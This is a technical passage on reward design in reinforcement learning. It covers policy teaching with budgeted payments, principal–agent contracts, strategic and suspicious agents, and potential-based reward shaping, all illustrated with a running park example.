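Zhang and Parkes let the designer attach a payment $\Delta(s)\ge 0$ to each state, and the agent plans with $R+\Delta$. If the designer knows the original reward $R$ and has a target policy $\pi_T$ in mind, a linear program gives the cheapest payments:

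$$\min_{\Delta}\ V_\Delta(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad (P_{\pi_T}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{\pi_T})^{-1}(R+\Delta)\ \ge\ \varepsilon\quad\text{for every other action } a$$

$$V_\Delta=\Delta+\gamma P_{\pi_T}V_\Delta,\qquad V_\Delta(s_0)\le D_{\max},\qquad \Delta\ge 0$$

$V_\Delta(s_0)$ is the discounted total the agent collects from the starting state if it follows the target, and $D_{\max}$ is the budget. The first constraint is the Ng–Russell inequalities with a margin of $\gamma\varepsilon$ in action value. If the program has no solution, no payments within budget make the target better than every alternative by that margin.

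In the park, a payment of 1.5 for stepping onto the path gives a margin in action value of 0.5 at S and 0.55 at W. A payment of 1.67 on arrival costs the same, because it is worth 1.5 at S after discounting, but it widens the margin at W to about 2.2. The keeper should therefore pay on arrival. This requires payments that depend on the action, an extension that Zhang and Parkes call trivial.

The method relies on several assumptions about the agent:

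- It faces finitely many states and actions, and its own reward is bounded and stays the same over time.
- It works out an optimal policy for whatever reward it faces.
- It adds payments to its own reward one for one.
- It considers only the current payments, and ignores how its behaviour might affect later offers.
- The designer can observe its whole policy.

Zhang and Parkes assume that the agent plans perfectly, has stable preferences and is short-sighted. They concede that these traits are hard to find in practice, but expect mild violations to cause little trouble. The agent need not understand its own preferences, as long as its behaviour eventually settles on the best policy. A designer who sees only some of the agent's trajectories can estimate its reward from those.

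### Choosing the best policy the budget can buy

A designer with a reward $G$ of their own wants the policy that earns the most $G$ among those the agent will follow for payments within budget. A teacher, for example, may approve of many study habits without knowing which ones a limited supply of gold stars can encourage. Zhang and Parkes prove that finding the best policy within budget is NP-hard, although a linear program can find the smallest payments that induce any given policy.

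Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose among items with weights $c_i$ and values $v_i$ for a bag of capacity $C$. In the decision process, the agent comes to each item in turn and takes it or leaves it. Taking item $i$ gives the agent a reward of $-c_i\gamma^{-i}$ and the designer a reward of $v_i\gamma^{-i}$. The factor $\gamma^{-i}$ cancels the discounting, so the agent's total reward is minus the total weight of the items it takes, and the designer's is their total value.

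Without payment, the agent takes no items. A payment of $c_i\gamma^{-i}$ is just enough to make it willing to take item $i$, and uses up $c_i$ of the budget. With a spending limit of $C$, finding the best payments is therefore the same as finding the best way to fill the bag. Suppose the budget is 10, and three items use up 6, 5 and 5 of it and are worth 9, 7 and 7 to the designer. The first item offers the most value per unit of budget, but paying for it leaves only 4, which is too little for either of the others. Paying for the other two uses the whole budget and gives the designer a value of 14 instead of 9.

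To solve moderate cases exactly, Zhang and Parkes write the problem as a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable $X_{sa}$ equals 1 if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, with exactly one 1 per state. The agent's choice then becomes

$$V(s)\ge Q(s,a),\qquad V(s)\le Q(s,a)+M(1-X_{sa})$$

where $M$ is a large constant. If $X_{sa}=1$, the two constraints force $V(s)=Q(s,a)$, so $a$ must be a best action under the agent's reward plus payments. If $X_{sa}=0$, the constant makes the second constraint harmless. The program uses the same switches to compute the designer's value and the money spent under the policy the agent actually chooses.

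Problems with five actions and 16 states took about 20 seconds to solve on a 2008 desktop computer, and those with 20 states took four to seven minutes. This is much faster than checking all $5^{20}$ policies (about 95 trillion), but the time still appeared to grow exponentially with the number of states.

### Finding out what the agent wants

Usually the designer doesn't know the agent's own reward. Zhang and Parkes rule out asking, because people find it hard to put numbers on individual states and have no obligation to answer. Their alternative, active indirect elicitation, learns from how the agent responds to offers. For a fixed target policy it works as follows:

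1. Observe the agent without payments. Its policy is optimal under its own reward $R$, which gives a set of Ng–Russell inequalities on $R$.
2. Guess a reward $\hat R$ that satisfies every inequality so far, and for which some payments within budget would induce the target with the required margin.
3. Offer payments $\hat\Delta$ that would induce the target if the guess were right.
4. Observe the agent's new policy $\pi'$. If it is the target, stop.
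5. Otherwise, $\pi'$ must be optimal under $R+\hat\Delta$. Add the inequalities below and return to step 2.

$$(P_{\pi'}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{\pi'})^{-1}(R+\hat\Delta)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action } a$$

If no guess remains at step 2, no payments within budget can induce the target with that margin.

Suppose the keeper can spend 4.5 per walker, pays on arrival, and measures payments by their value at S. Without an offer, the walker crosses the lawn, so crossing must be worth at least 9, the value of the path without payment. The keeper can ignore values above 13, because the budget is too small to make the path better than crossing by 0.5. The keeper's first guess is 11, the middle of the range, so the first offer is $11-9+0.5=2.5$, which makes the path worth 11.5. This walker values crossing at 12 and still crosses, so the keeper learns the value is at least 11.5. The next guess is 12.25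 and the next offer is 3.75, which makes the path worth 12.75, and the walker takes it.

The keeper never finds out that the grass is worth 12, and pays 0.25 more than the margin requires. The elicitation method stops at the first payments that work, even if cheaper ones exist.

Seeing the whole policy would have saved a round. Without payment, a walker placed at W would turn back to cross the lawn, since $0.9\times12=10.8$ is more than the 10 for going forward. Seeing that choice would show that the value of the grass is above 11.1. The next guess would then be about 12.06, and the offer of 3.56 would succeed immediately.

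The margin also ensures that the search ends. In the park, a failed guess of 11 ruled out everything up to 11.5, and in general a failed guess rules out a small cube of rewards around it. Only finitely many such cubes fit into the space of possible rewards, so the search ends however the designer picks the guesses. There can be as many as $(R_{\max}/\delta)^{|S|}$ cubes, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the agent's reward and $\delta=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$.

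A designer who always guesses the centroid, the centre of mass of the remaining rewards, needs far fewer rounds. Any flat cut through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side, so every failure removes at least 37% of what is left. The number of rounds is then at most

$$|S|\,\log_b\frac{R_{\max}}{\delta},\qquad b=\frac{1}{1-1/e}\approx1.58$$

For 20 states, $R_{\max}=4$, $\gamma=0.7$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 330 rounds, whereas the bound for arbitrary guesses is about $10^{65}$. Computing the centroid exactly is intractable, but averaging randomly sampled rewards gives nearly the same bound with high probability. Sampling still takes time proportional to $|S|^6$, so Zhang and Parkes prefer a heuristic that chooses the guess and the payments together to maximize the smallest slack in any inequality. The guess then lies well inside the remaining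 region, so a failure removes a large part of that region.

They tried the heuristic in a simulated advertising network, where an advertiser pays a publisher to arrange a website's links in a particular way. The heuristic needed about 10 rounds on average in problems with up to 100 states. That is a small number for software, but it would take an advertiser most of a year if each redesign took a month. Zhang and colleagues also used a simulated ad network in 2009, and extended the method to designers who observe only part of the agent's policy or care about only part of it.

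If the designer wants the best policy the budget allows instead of a fixed target, the search can't stop when the agent behaves as predicted, because the agent's true reward might allow something better. The designer keeps the best payments found so far and looks only for guesses about the agent's reward under which some payments would improve the result by at least a small amount $\kappa$. When no such guess remains, the best payments found give a result within $\kappa$ of the best possible.

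Zhang and Parkes tested this version on a simulated child who walks home from school past a park. The child enjoys the park and his parents would rather he skipped it, but their budget was usually only enough to get him to come home after a visit. In problems with up to 16 states, the slack heuristic needed fewer than seven rounds on average. Each average covers only ten random instances, all from this one kind of problem.

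The same loop also works when the designer changes something other than payments, such as the layout of a website. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, by Zhang, Chen and Parkes, covers such changes. It requires a known rule for how the agent decides and a limited set of possibilities for what the designer doesn't know about the agent.

### Bonuses with a guarantee

Zhang and Parkes's exact method slows down quickly as problems grow and has no approximation guarantee. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives efficient algorithms with such guarantees for two classes of environment. One of its examples is a navigation app that offers drivers coupons for exploring little-used roads. Economists call the designer the principal and problems of this kind principal–agent problems.

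Their budget $B$ limits the sum of all the bonuses on offer, whether or not the agent collects them. They say their methods can also handle a limit on only the bonuses the agent collects. In a small example with no discounting, the agent's favourite route is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the designer, a middle route is worth 7 and 3.5, and the designer's favourite is worth 6 and 5. With a budget of 1, the designer can get the agent to take the middle route. Getting it to take the designer's favourite would require a budget of 2.

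STAR, the algorithm for trees, gives each chosen action a bonus equal to its optimality gap under the original reward, like the raises behind the upper bounds in the previous section. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient bonuses leave the agent exactly as well off in every state as it would be without them, so the designer can set each bonus without adjusting the others.

STAR applies to environments with random transitions in which each state can be reached directly from at most one other. It works from the last states back to the first and records, for each state and each possible share of the budget, the most the designer can get. It does at least as well as the best solution with budget $B$ while spending at most $(1+\alpha)B$. Its running time is proportional to $|A||S|k(|S|/\alpha)^3$, where $k$ is the number of possible next states per action. A designer who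 can overspend by a few per cent therefore avoids the exponential search. In admissible policy teaching, by contrast, even a rough approximation is NP-hard in general.

In deterministic environments with $H$ steps, a designer with budget $B$ can induce a policy exactly when following it lowers the agent's total original reward by no more than $B$. The second algorithm, DFAR, keeps a list of pairs (the agent's total and the designer's total) and drops any pair that is no better than another on either total. If all rewards are multiples of some $\varepsilon$, the result is optimal. Otherwise, rounding requires at most $H\varepsilon$ of extra budget and lowers the designer's total by at most $H\varepsilon$.

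Both algorithms assume that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour. Bonuses that exactly close the gap always create ties, so a designer who can't rely on that assumption has to offer slightly larger bonuses. Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random five-step problems, where it did better on average than its guarantee at every level of rounding. The rewards were random numbers, so the simulations don't measure how much a navigation app could gain from real drivers.

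### Hidden actions, mistaken beliefs and several agents

The keeper may not be able to see which way a walker went. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes the standard model of hidden action, in which the principal sees only an outcome that depends partly on chance and must base non-negative payments on that outcome. Suppose the keeper stands at the far gate and sees only the walkers' shoes, which are clean 90% of the time by the path and 40% of the time across the lawn. A payment of $p$ for clean shoes (again measured at S) is worth $0.5p$ more in expectation to a walker who takes the path, so the keeper needs $p=3$ to add the required 1.5. The expected cost is $0.9\times3=2.7$ per walker, compared with 1.5 if the keeper could see the route.

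The walker now gains, because the path is worth 11.7 and the lawn was worth 10 before the keeper offered anything. The property behind STAR depends on being able to pay for the action itself.

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts hidden actions into a Markov decision process. When either the principal's or the agent's policy is fixed, the other has an ordinary decision process to solve, so standard learning algorithms can improve the two policies in turn.

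Learning what to pay from outcomes alone is slow. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) proves that when a principal repeats a one-step task $T$ times, the total shortfall from the best fixed payments grows, in the worst case, roughly as $T^{m/(m+1)}$, where $m$ is the number of distinguishable outcomes. Ignoring constants, the shortfall over a million rounds is about 10,000 for two outcomes and 285,000 for ten. Basing payments on finer distinctions can improve the best contract, but the principal takes longer to find it.

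An agent may also be wrong about where its actions lead. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the least-payment linear program to this case. The incentive constraints use the transition probabilities the agent believes in, while the cost uses the true ones. The program therefore favours payments for events whose probability the agent overestimates. If the agent believes an action leads to some state 50% of the time and the true figure is 10%, a payment of 3 in that state has an expected value of 1.5 to the agent and an expected cost of 0.3 to the principal.

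In 20 small random problems, Yılmaz and colleagues found that principals promised more to mistaken agents than to well-informed ones but paid out less, and ended up better off. The mistaken agents earned less than they expected. A teacher or an employer might well consider this unfair, and it should stop working once the agent learns from what it receives. If the principal doesn't know the agent's beliefs, it can use a version of the elicitation loop. The principal picks a model from a list of candidates according to the model's current probability, pays as if the agent held that model, and updates the probabilities from what the agent does.

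A budget also links payments made at different times. In the two-period task of *The Design of Optimal Dependency and Rewards* (2025), a larger reward for performing only in the second period makes an agent who skipped the first more likely to perform in the second, but it also gives agents a reason to skip the first. The best scheme offers the whole budget to an agent who performs in both periods.

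With several agents, the budget makes the computation much harder. *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a principal who spends one budget on agents in sequence. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result, even when all the agents are identical. *One Action Too Many* (2025) considers agents who work on a joint project. Efficient approximation remains possible if there is a budget but each agent only chooses whether to work, or if agents choose among many combinations of actions but there is no budget. If there is a budget and agents choose among many combinations, efficient approximation requires a restriction on how their contributions combine.

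Promises can also be cheaper when there are several agents. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Monderer and Tennenholtz in which the designer doesn't always have to pay what they offered. Suppose two walkers are happy to take the path together, but neither wants to take it alone. The keeper can promise to compensate anyone who takes the path alone. Both then take it, so the keeper pays nothing.

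For agents that adjust their behaviour by trial and error, *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) gives payments that lead a group to a chosen equilibrium while the average payment per round falls to zero. The designer of the payments must know the desired outcome in advance. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) drops that requirement and uses the payments to learn what the agents want. Huang, Thoma and colleagues steer agents whose learning rule is unknown. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, Helou (2026) considers a principal who is also learning, and who first estimates which payments change the agent's behaviour and then uses them to steer it. The average loss in their combined reward tends to zero if the agent learns well enough and explores.

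### Agents that hold out for more

Elicitation assumes that the agent answers each offer honestly, but an agent that expects more offers may not. Suppose the walker from the elicitation example values the grass at 10. The first offer makes the path worth 11.5, and an honest walker accepts. A walker who refuses loses 1.5 that day, but the keeper concludes that the grass is worth at least 11.5 to the walker and raises the offer by 1.25, which puts the walker ahead after two more visits.

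A second refusal loses the walker 2.75 and raises the offer by another 0.625, to 4.375, so the walker recovers the loss in five visits. A third refusal would imply that the grass is worth at least 13.375. The keeper's budget can't cover that, so the keeper would give up and stop paying. A patient walker therefore refuses twice and then keeps to the path.

The reply by Zhang and colleagues generalises this. A sufficiently patient agent ends up following the target policy, provided that

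- the designer cares only about whether the agent adopts the target, and not about the cost,
- the agent prefers any offer to none, and
- payments within budget can induce the target.

Such an agent may bargain, but it won't let the designer give up. Patience matters because payments based on a false impression of the agent's reward may make another policy slightly better for the agent in the short term. A patient agent forgoes that gain so that the designer keeps paying.

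The result doesn't limit how much the agent can extract. In the example, the keeper pays 4.375 for something an offer of 1.5 would have bought. The result also doesn't cover a designer looking for the best affordable policy, a case Zhang and Parkes left open. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies far-sighted agents whose rewards and actions the principal can't see. In that setting, the principal has to design the scheme so that the agent gains nothing by misleading it for the sake of later rounds. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) constructs a nearly optimal payment policy that works for a far-sighted agent however the agent breaks ties.

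### Agents that suspect the reward

An agent may instead doubt that the reward it sees is the real one. Banihashem and colleagues consider an agent that sees only the designed reward $\hat R$ but will be judged by the original reward $R$. The agent suspects that someone made the smallest Euclidean change to $R$ that lets a target policy outscore the others by a fixed margin. Their designer is an attacker who can raise or lower any reward, but an agent would have the same suspicion about a teacher who solved the same optimization problem.

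The agent can work out the target, because it is the optimal policy under $\hat R$. It can also work out the direction of the change from the known structure of the smallest Euclidean change. Only the size remains unknown, so the agent picks the policy with the best score in the worst case. In terms of the discounted shares of time $\psi$ spent on each state–action pair, it solves

$$\max_{\psi}\ \langle\psi,\hat R\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big\langle\psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}-\psi^{\pi_\dagger},\,\psi\big\rangle\ \ge\ 0$$

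with one constraint for each neighbour of the target $\pi_\dagger$ that trails it by exactly the margin. The solution's score under the original reward is never lower than its score under the designed one.

If the keeper used the Euclidean design from the minimum-change program, with the finished state's reward fixed, a trusting walker would always take the path. A suspicious one would cross the lawn about 64% of the time, because the possible changes to the lawn and path rewards cancel out at that mixture. The walker then scores about 0.964, whatever the size of the changes. Under the original reward, always crossing would score 1 and always taking the path 0.9. In the four-state chain of Banihashem and colleagues, the suspicious agent scored 0.03 under the original reward, compared with −0.42 for the target policy and 0.34 for the best policy.

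Suspicion lowers the agent's score when the reward is genuine. If nobody had changed the park's reward, the suspicious walker would still cross the lawn 64% of the time and score 0.964 instead of the 0.997 it could get by taking the path. The agent can limit such mistakes by deciding in advance how large a margin it considers suspicious. If it sets this limit below the margin the designer used, it follows the target as though it had no suspicions. If it sets the limit too high, it may reject an honest reward. The agent can measure the margin between the best policy and its neighbours, but it can't tell from this whether somebody created that margin. An honest teacher therefore has good reason to tell the agent what they changed.

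## Giving earlier feedback without changing the optimal policy

So far, the designer has changed what the agent prefers. When the original reward already favours the right policy, the remaining problem is that the reward arrives late. A Q-learning agent updates its estimate of an action's value using the immediate reward and its current estimate for the next state. If a path has twenty steps and a reward only at the end, the first time the agent reaches the goal, it raises its estimate for the last step only. The second time, it raises the estimate for the step before that, and it has to reach the goal about twenty times before the estimate for the first step changes.

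### Why hand-made bonuses go wrong

Rewarding progress gives an agent earlier feedback, but it can also teach the agent to go in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent earned reward for driving towards the goal and lost none for driving away, so it rode in loops with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on part of each loop.

In a simpler case, four positions in a row lead to a goal with a reward of 100. Each step gives −1, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. An agent that moves back and forth gains 1 every two steps, so it can collect unlimited reward by never reaching the goal.

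Rewarding only correct actions doesn't prevent this. Devidze and colleagues picked five cells in a grid of 49, favouring the entrances to rooms, and gave a reward of 1 for the best action in each and −1 for the other actions. Agents trained on this reward settled on suboptimal behaviour. An agent can take the best action in one of the five cells, step back from the next cell without penalty, and repeat. At their discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 every two steps is worth about 10.3 if every move succeeds, while reaching the goal gives 10. Jeon, Heim and colleagues warn in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* that naive shaping rewards for robots can also conflict with the desired behaviour and make performance erratic.

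### Potential-based shaping

All these bonuses pay for progress without charging for its loss. Ng and colleagues correct this by giving each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adding the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, a step forward adds 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3, so moving back and forth loses 2 points per round trip, as it did under the original reward.

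Their theorem is that adding $F$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. To prove it, add up the shaping rewards along any route $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent gains $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ when it arrives at $s_t$ and loses the same amount when it leaves, so everything between the two ends of the route cancels. If the process runs forever and the potential is bounded, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't influence that, because it is already in $s_0$. Averaging over random transitions gives, for every policy $\pi$,

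$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{shaped}}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

The value of every action in a given state falls by the same amount, so no optimality gap changes. Because this holds for every policy, near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

Other additions can leave the optimal policy unchanged, but only in particular environments. A bonus of 0.5 for stepping onto the path doesn't have the potential form, yet crossing the lawn remains optimal in the keeper's park, at 10 against 9.5 for the path. In a park where crossing was worth 9.4, the same bonus would make the path optimal. Ng and colleagues prove that every addition without the potential form changes the optimal policy in some environment, apart from those that only rescale the reward. A designer who knows neither the transition probabilities nor the original reward therefore needs the potential form to guarantee that the optimal policy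 stays the same. A designer who knows both can use any of the wider range of changes that Skalse and colleagues describe.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives this from the discounted time a policy spends on each transition. An addition to the reward changes a policy's return by the sum of the additions for each transition, weighted by that time. With the potential form, the weights cancel and leave a constant. With any other form, they generally remain in the sum, so the designer would have to tune the addition to the transition probabilities to preserve the ranking of policies.

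### Where episodes end

If an episode stops after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ does not vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The agent receives a reward of 0 for entering the first, which has a potential of 1,000, and a reward of 100 for entering the second, which has a potential of 10. From a starting state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100+10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the first final state, despite its reward of 0, whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $10/99$, or about 0.1.

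Setting the potential of every final state to zero solves the problem, because the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has accumulated. It doesn't work to set the last shaping reward to zero instead, since the states just before the end may also have unequal potentials.

With discounting, even a single final state needs a potential of zero. Suppose the far side of the park had a potential of −12. All routes share the term $-\Phi(S)$, so we can leave it out. Crossing the lawn would then be worth $10-0.9\times12=-0.8$, taking the path $9-0.81\times12=-0.72$, and circling forever 0, so the walker would never arrive.

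If training stops an episode after 250 steps, the state the agent has reached also counts as final and must have a potential of zero in that episode. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

### The lawn remains the best route

Ng and colleagues suggest using the optimal values of the original task as the potential. In the park these are 10 at S, 10 at W and 0 at the end. The reward for the path becomes $0+0.9\times10-10=-1$, and the reward for the lawn becomes $10+0-10=0$.

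| Action | Original reward | Original, shaped | With a fine of 1.5 | With the fine, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 10 | 0 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| Path | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Back | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.9 |

Each shaped reward is now the negative of the action's optimality gap. The best action in every state has a shaped reward of 0 and every other action has a lower one, so a walker who looks only one step ahead chooses correctly.

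The lawn is still the optimal choice after the original reward is shaped. No potential can change this, because shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(S)$ from the values of both actions at S. A keeper who wants walkers on the path must first change which route is optimal, for instance with the fine of 1.5, and can then shape the new reward. Under the fine, the optimal values are 9 at S and 10 at W. Using them as the potential gives the last column, where the path has the higher reward at the first step.

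The discount factor in the formula is easy to forget. If the keeper left it out and used $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ with the same potentials, all four shaped rewards in the original park would be 0, so every policy would be optimal, including circling forever.

### When nobody has solved the task

A designer who knows the optimal value of every state has already solved the task. That may be acceptable for a teacher who wants someone else to learn the solution, but other designers have to estimate the values. Ng and colleagues did this for a grid where every step gives a reward of -1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time. They estimated the number of steps to the goal by dividing the distance by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. When the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they estimated the remaining steps from the number of flags left.

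Another way is to solve a coarser version of the task. Devidze and colleagues tested this on a task in which an agent has to pick up a key near one end of a line and carry it to the other end. They divided the line into 20 segments, which gives 40 states because the model also records whether the agent has the key. They then used the optimal values of this small model as the potential for the full task. Over 40 runs, agents with the shaped reward learned the task, while agents with the original reward did not.

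Even a perfect potential can fail if the learner starts from unsuitable estimates. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial estimates are higher by $\Phi(s)$. If both usually pick the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, they also behave identically. A designer who can't access the agent's internals can therefore use shaping to put prior knowledge into the initial estimates, as textbooks advise. But shaping adds to the agent's existing estimates, which may be far off.

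Suppose the walker has the shaped original rewards from the table and starts with an estimate of −20 for every action. If it tries the path first, its estimate for the path moves towards $-1+0.9\times(-20)=-19$. That is higher than the −20 for the untried lawn, so the walker keeps choosing the path until a random move takes it across the grass. If the initial estimates are too high instead, the estimate for each action falls when the agent tries it, so the agent has to try all of them, often several times.

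In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested how an agent's initial value estimates affect learning with shaped rewards. They used a 25-by-25 grid, with the exact optimal values as the potential. The agent soon found the route when its estimates started at 0, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

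Their remedy is to add the same constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. In the park, raising the potentials of S and W by 20 changes the path's reward to −3. The path's estimate then moves towards −21, below the estimate for the untried lawn, and the walker switches to the lawn. In their grid experiments with a reward only at the goal, only the shift that matched the initial estimates led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps, even though such a shift is irrelevant in theory because it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

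The shift has a drawback at the end of episodes. In a version of the grid with a reward of −1 per step, the matching shift made the potentials strongly negative, so final states, with a potential of 0, looked attractive to the agent. These included any state where it ran out of time. In some runs the agent learned the route very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a spot where the time limit had once stopped it.

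Müller and Kudenko also tested incomplete potentials, using a neural network as the learner and ten training runs per setting. In Cart Pole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, the potential measured only the pole's angle and ignored the limits of the track. Agents learned faster and reached a better policy than without shaping when the shift lowered the reward per step or left it unchanged, but they scored close to zero when the shift raised it. In Mountain Car, a car has to swing back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. The potential was the car's speed, although the car must slow down each time it turns round. Of the shifts tried, agents solved the task reliably only with those that added 0 or 1 to the reward per step. Adding 1, which cancels the usual −1 per step, worked best.

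Another difficulty is that small steps in the right direction can earn a negative shaping reward. When potentials are positive, the shaping reward is positive only if the potential grows by more than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a potential of 50, for example, a step that raises the potential by 0.4 earns a negative reward. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by using potentials that grow exponentially.

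*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) observes that designers rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly rely on heuristic rewards that may bias the result. One likely reason is that potential-based shaping requires a good potential. In *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, Halconruy (2025) notes that an earlier analysis of how shaping speeds up learning assumes a sufficiently accurate value estimate is available beforehand, and asks how an agent could learn one instead.

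### Potentials that change during learning

An agent's own value estimates improve with experience, so a designer may want to update the potential as they do. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this preserves the optimal policies if each step uses the potential in force at departure and the one in force at arrival:

$$F_k(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s')-\Phi_k(s)$$

The sum still telescopes as long as the potentials stay bounded and final states keep a potential of zero. Suppose the keeper raises the potential of W from 10 to 12 while the walker is on the way there. The path now gives a reward of $0.9\times12-10=0.8$, and going forward gives $10-12=-2$. The total is $0.8-0.9\times2=-1$, the same as before. If the keeper forgot the update and subtracted the old 10 when the walker left W, going forward would give 0, and the path would be worth 0.8 in total, more than the lawn.

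This mistake is easy to make in learners that store past transitions and reuse them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes two ways to handle stored transitions. If the learner keeps the old departure term and recomputes only the arrival term, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. If it recomputes both terms with the current potential, the reward has the safe form at that moment. Each update to the potential then leaves the optimal policies the same but changes the values the learner is trying to estimate, and the theorem does not establish whether the learner will converge.

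Bahrpeyma also points out that the guarantee holds only for a process whose state includes whatever the potential depends on.

| What the potential depends on | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| A schedule set in advance | The task, with the time step added to the state |
| A summary of experience that evolves predictably, such as visit counts | The task, with that summary added to the state |
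| The learner's own estimates or current policy | A process that includes the learner's internals, which does not imply the same for the original task |
| Later information, used for the arrival term only | Nothing |

The third row is awkward because the learner's own estimates are the easiest source of better potentials to get. Updating the potential from them may well help, but the theorem for the original task no longer guarantees the result. Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't hold for potentials that change either, so the designer can't predict their effect by treating them as initial estimates.

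### Bonuses outside the potential form

Many agents receive a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which encourages exploration but can also change the optimal policy. Bahrpeyma reviews several corrections that prevent this under extra conditions. In one, by Forbes and colleagues, the designer may add any bonus as long as later deductions cancel its discounted value before the episode ends. At a discount factor of 0.9, cancelling a bonus of 1 two steps later takes a deduction of $1/0.9^2\approx1.23$. The bonuses and deductions sum to zero after discounting whatever the policy, so the optimal policies stay the same, but the method needs episodes that end.

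A later method by the same group drops that requirement. It uses the learner's value estimates to adjust each bonus so that actions that are worse at the task stay worse after the bonus is added. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that demands long exploration, it kept the benefit of the bonuses, which earlier corrections had lost. The guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies, and in practice the quality of the adjustments depends on the accuracy of the value estimates.

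Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker property for potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. If such a potential is bounded and only rises during training, the bonuses eventually become too small to matter, and the agent's policy gets arbitrarily close to optimal. The agent may still behave poorly before then.

These results apply only to rewards added to the original one. If a designer replaces the original reward, for example with a model trained on human judgements, they need a separate proof that the replacement has the same optimal policies.

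### Adding a cost for unwanted outcomes

A designer can also accept some risk to the optimal policy and limit its size. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, subtract a preference cost from the task reward:

$$r_\beta(s,a)=r(s,a)-\beta\,c(s,a)$$

The cost $c$ measures how far the outcomes of an action differ from the outcomes the designer prefers. (They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The weight $\beta$ determines how much the preference counts. If the cost lies between 0 and $C_{\max}$, the best policy under the new reward loses at most $\beta C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ of task value. If every state has a single best action, and it beats all others by at least $\Delta$ in action value, that action remains optimal whenever

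$$\frac{\beta\,C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}<\Delta$$

The left side is the largest total cost the agent could incur, so below this threshold the costs can't close the gap. In the park, $\Delta$ is 1. If the keeper's cost is 1 for crossing the lawn and 0 for everything else, the condition guarantees that crossing the lawn remains optimal for weights below 0.1. The walker actually switches at a weight of 1, because it would incur the cost only once. The guaranteed threshold is therefore ten times lower than the actual one, and this factor grows as the discount factor approaches 1.

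If two actions are equally good at the task but differ in cost, however, any positive weight rules out the higher-cost one. The remaining action is still optimal for the task. With a very large weight, the agent minimises its total cost and uses the task reward only to choose among the lowest-cost policies. Wu and colleagues give a one-step example in which one action earns 1 at a cost of $\log 4$ and the other earns nothing at no cost. The agent gives up the reward once the weight exceeds $1/\log 4$, or about 0.72. The keeper would welcome this switch because the preference is part of the goal, but it would be a failure for a designer who meant the cost only as guidance.

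Wu and colleagues tested a small penalty weight in a grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The penalty rose with the straight-line distance to the goal. After two million training steps, agents with a weight of 0.01 succeeded 98% of the time on average, compared with 90.5% without the penalty. When a search procedure chose the weight, the average weight it tried fell from about 0.11 in the first round to 0.02 in the fourth.

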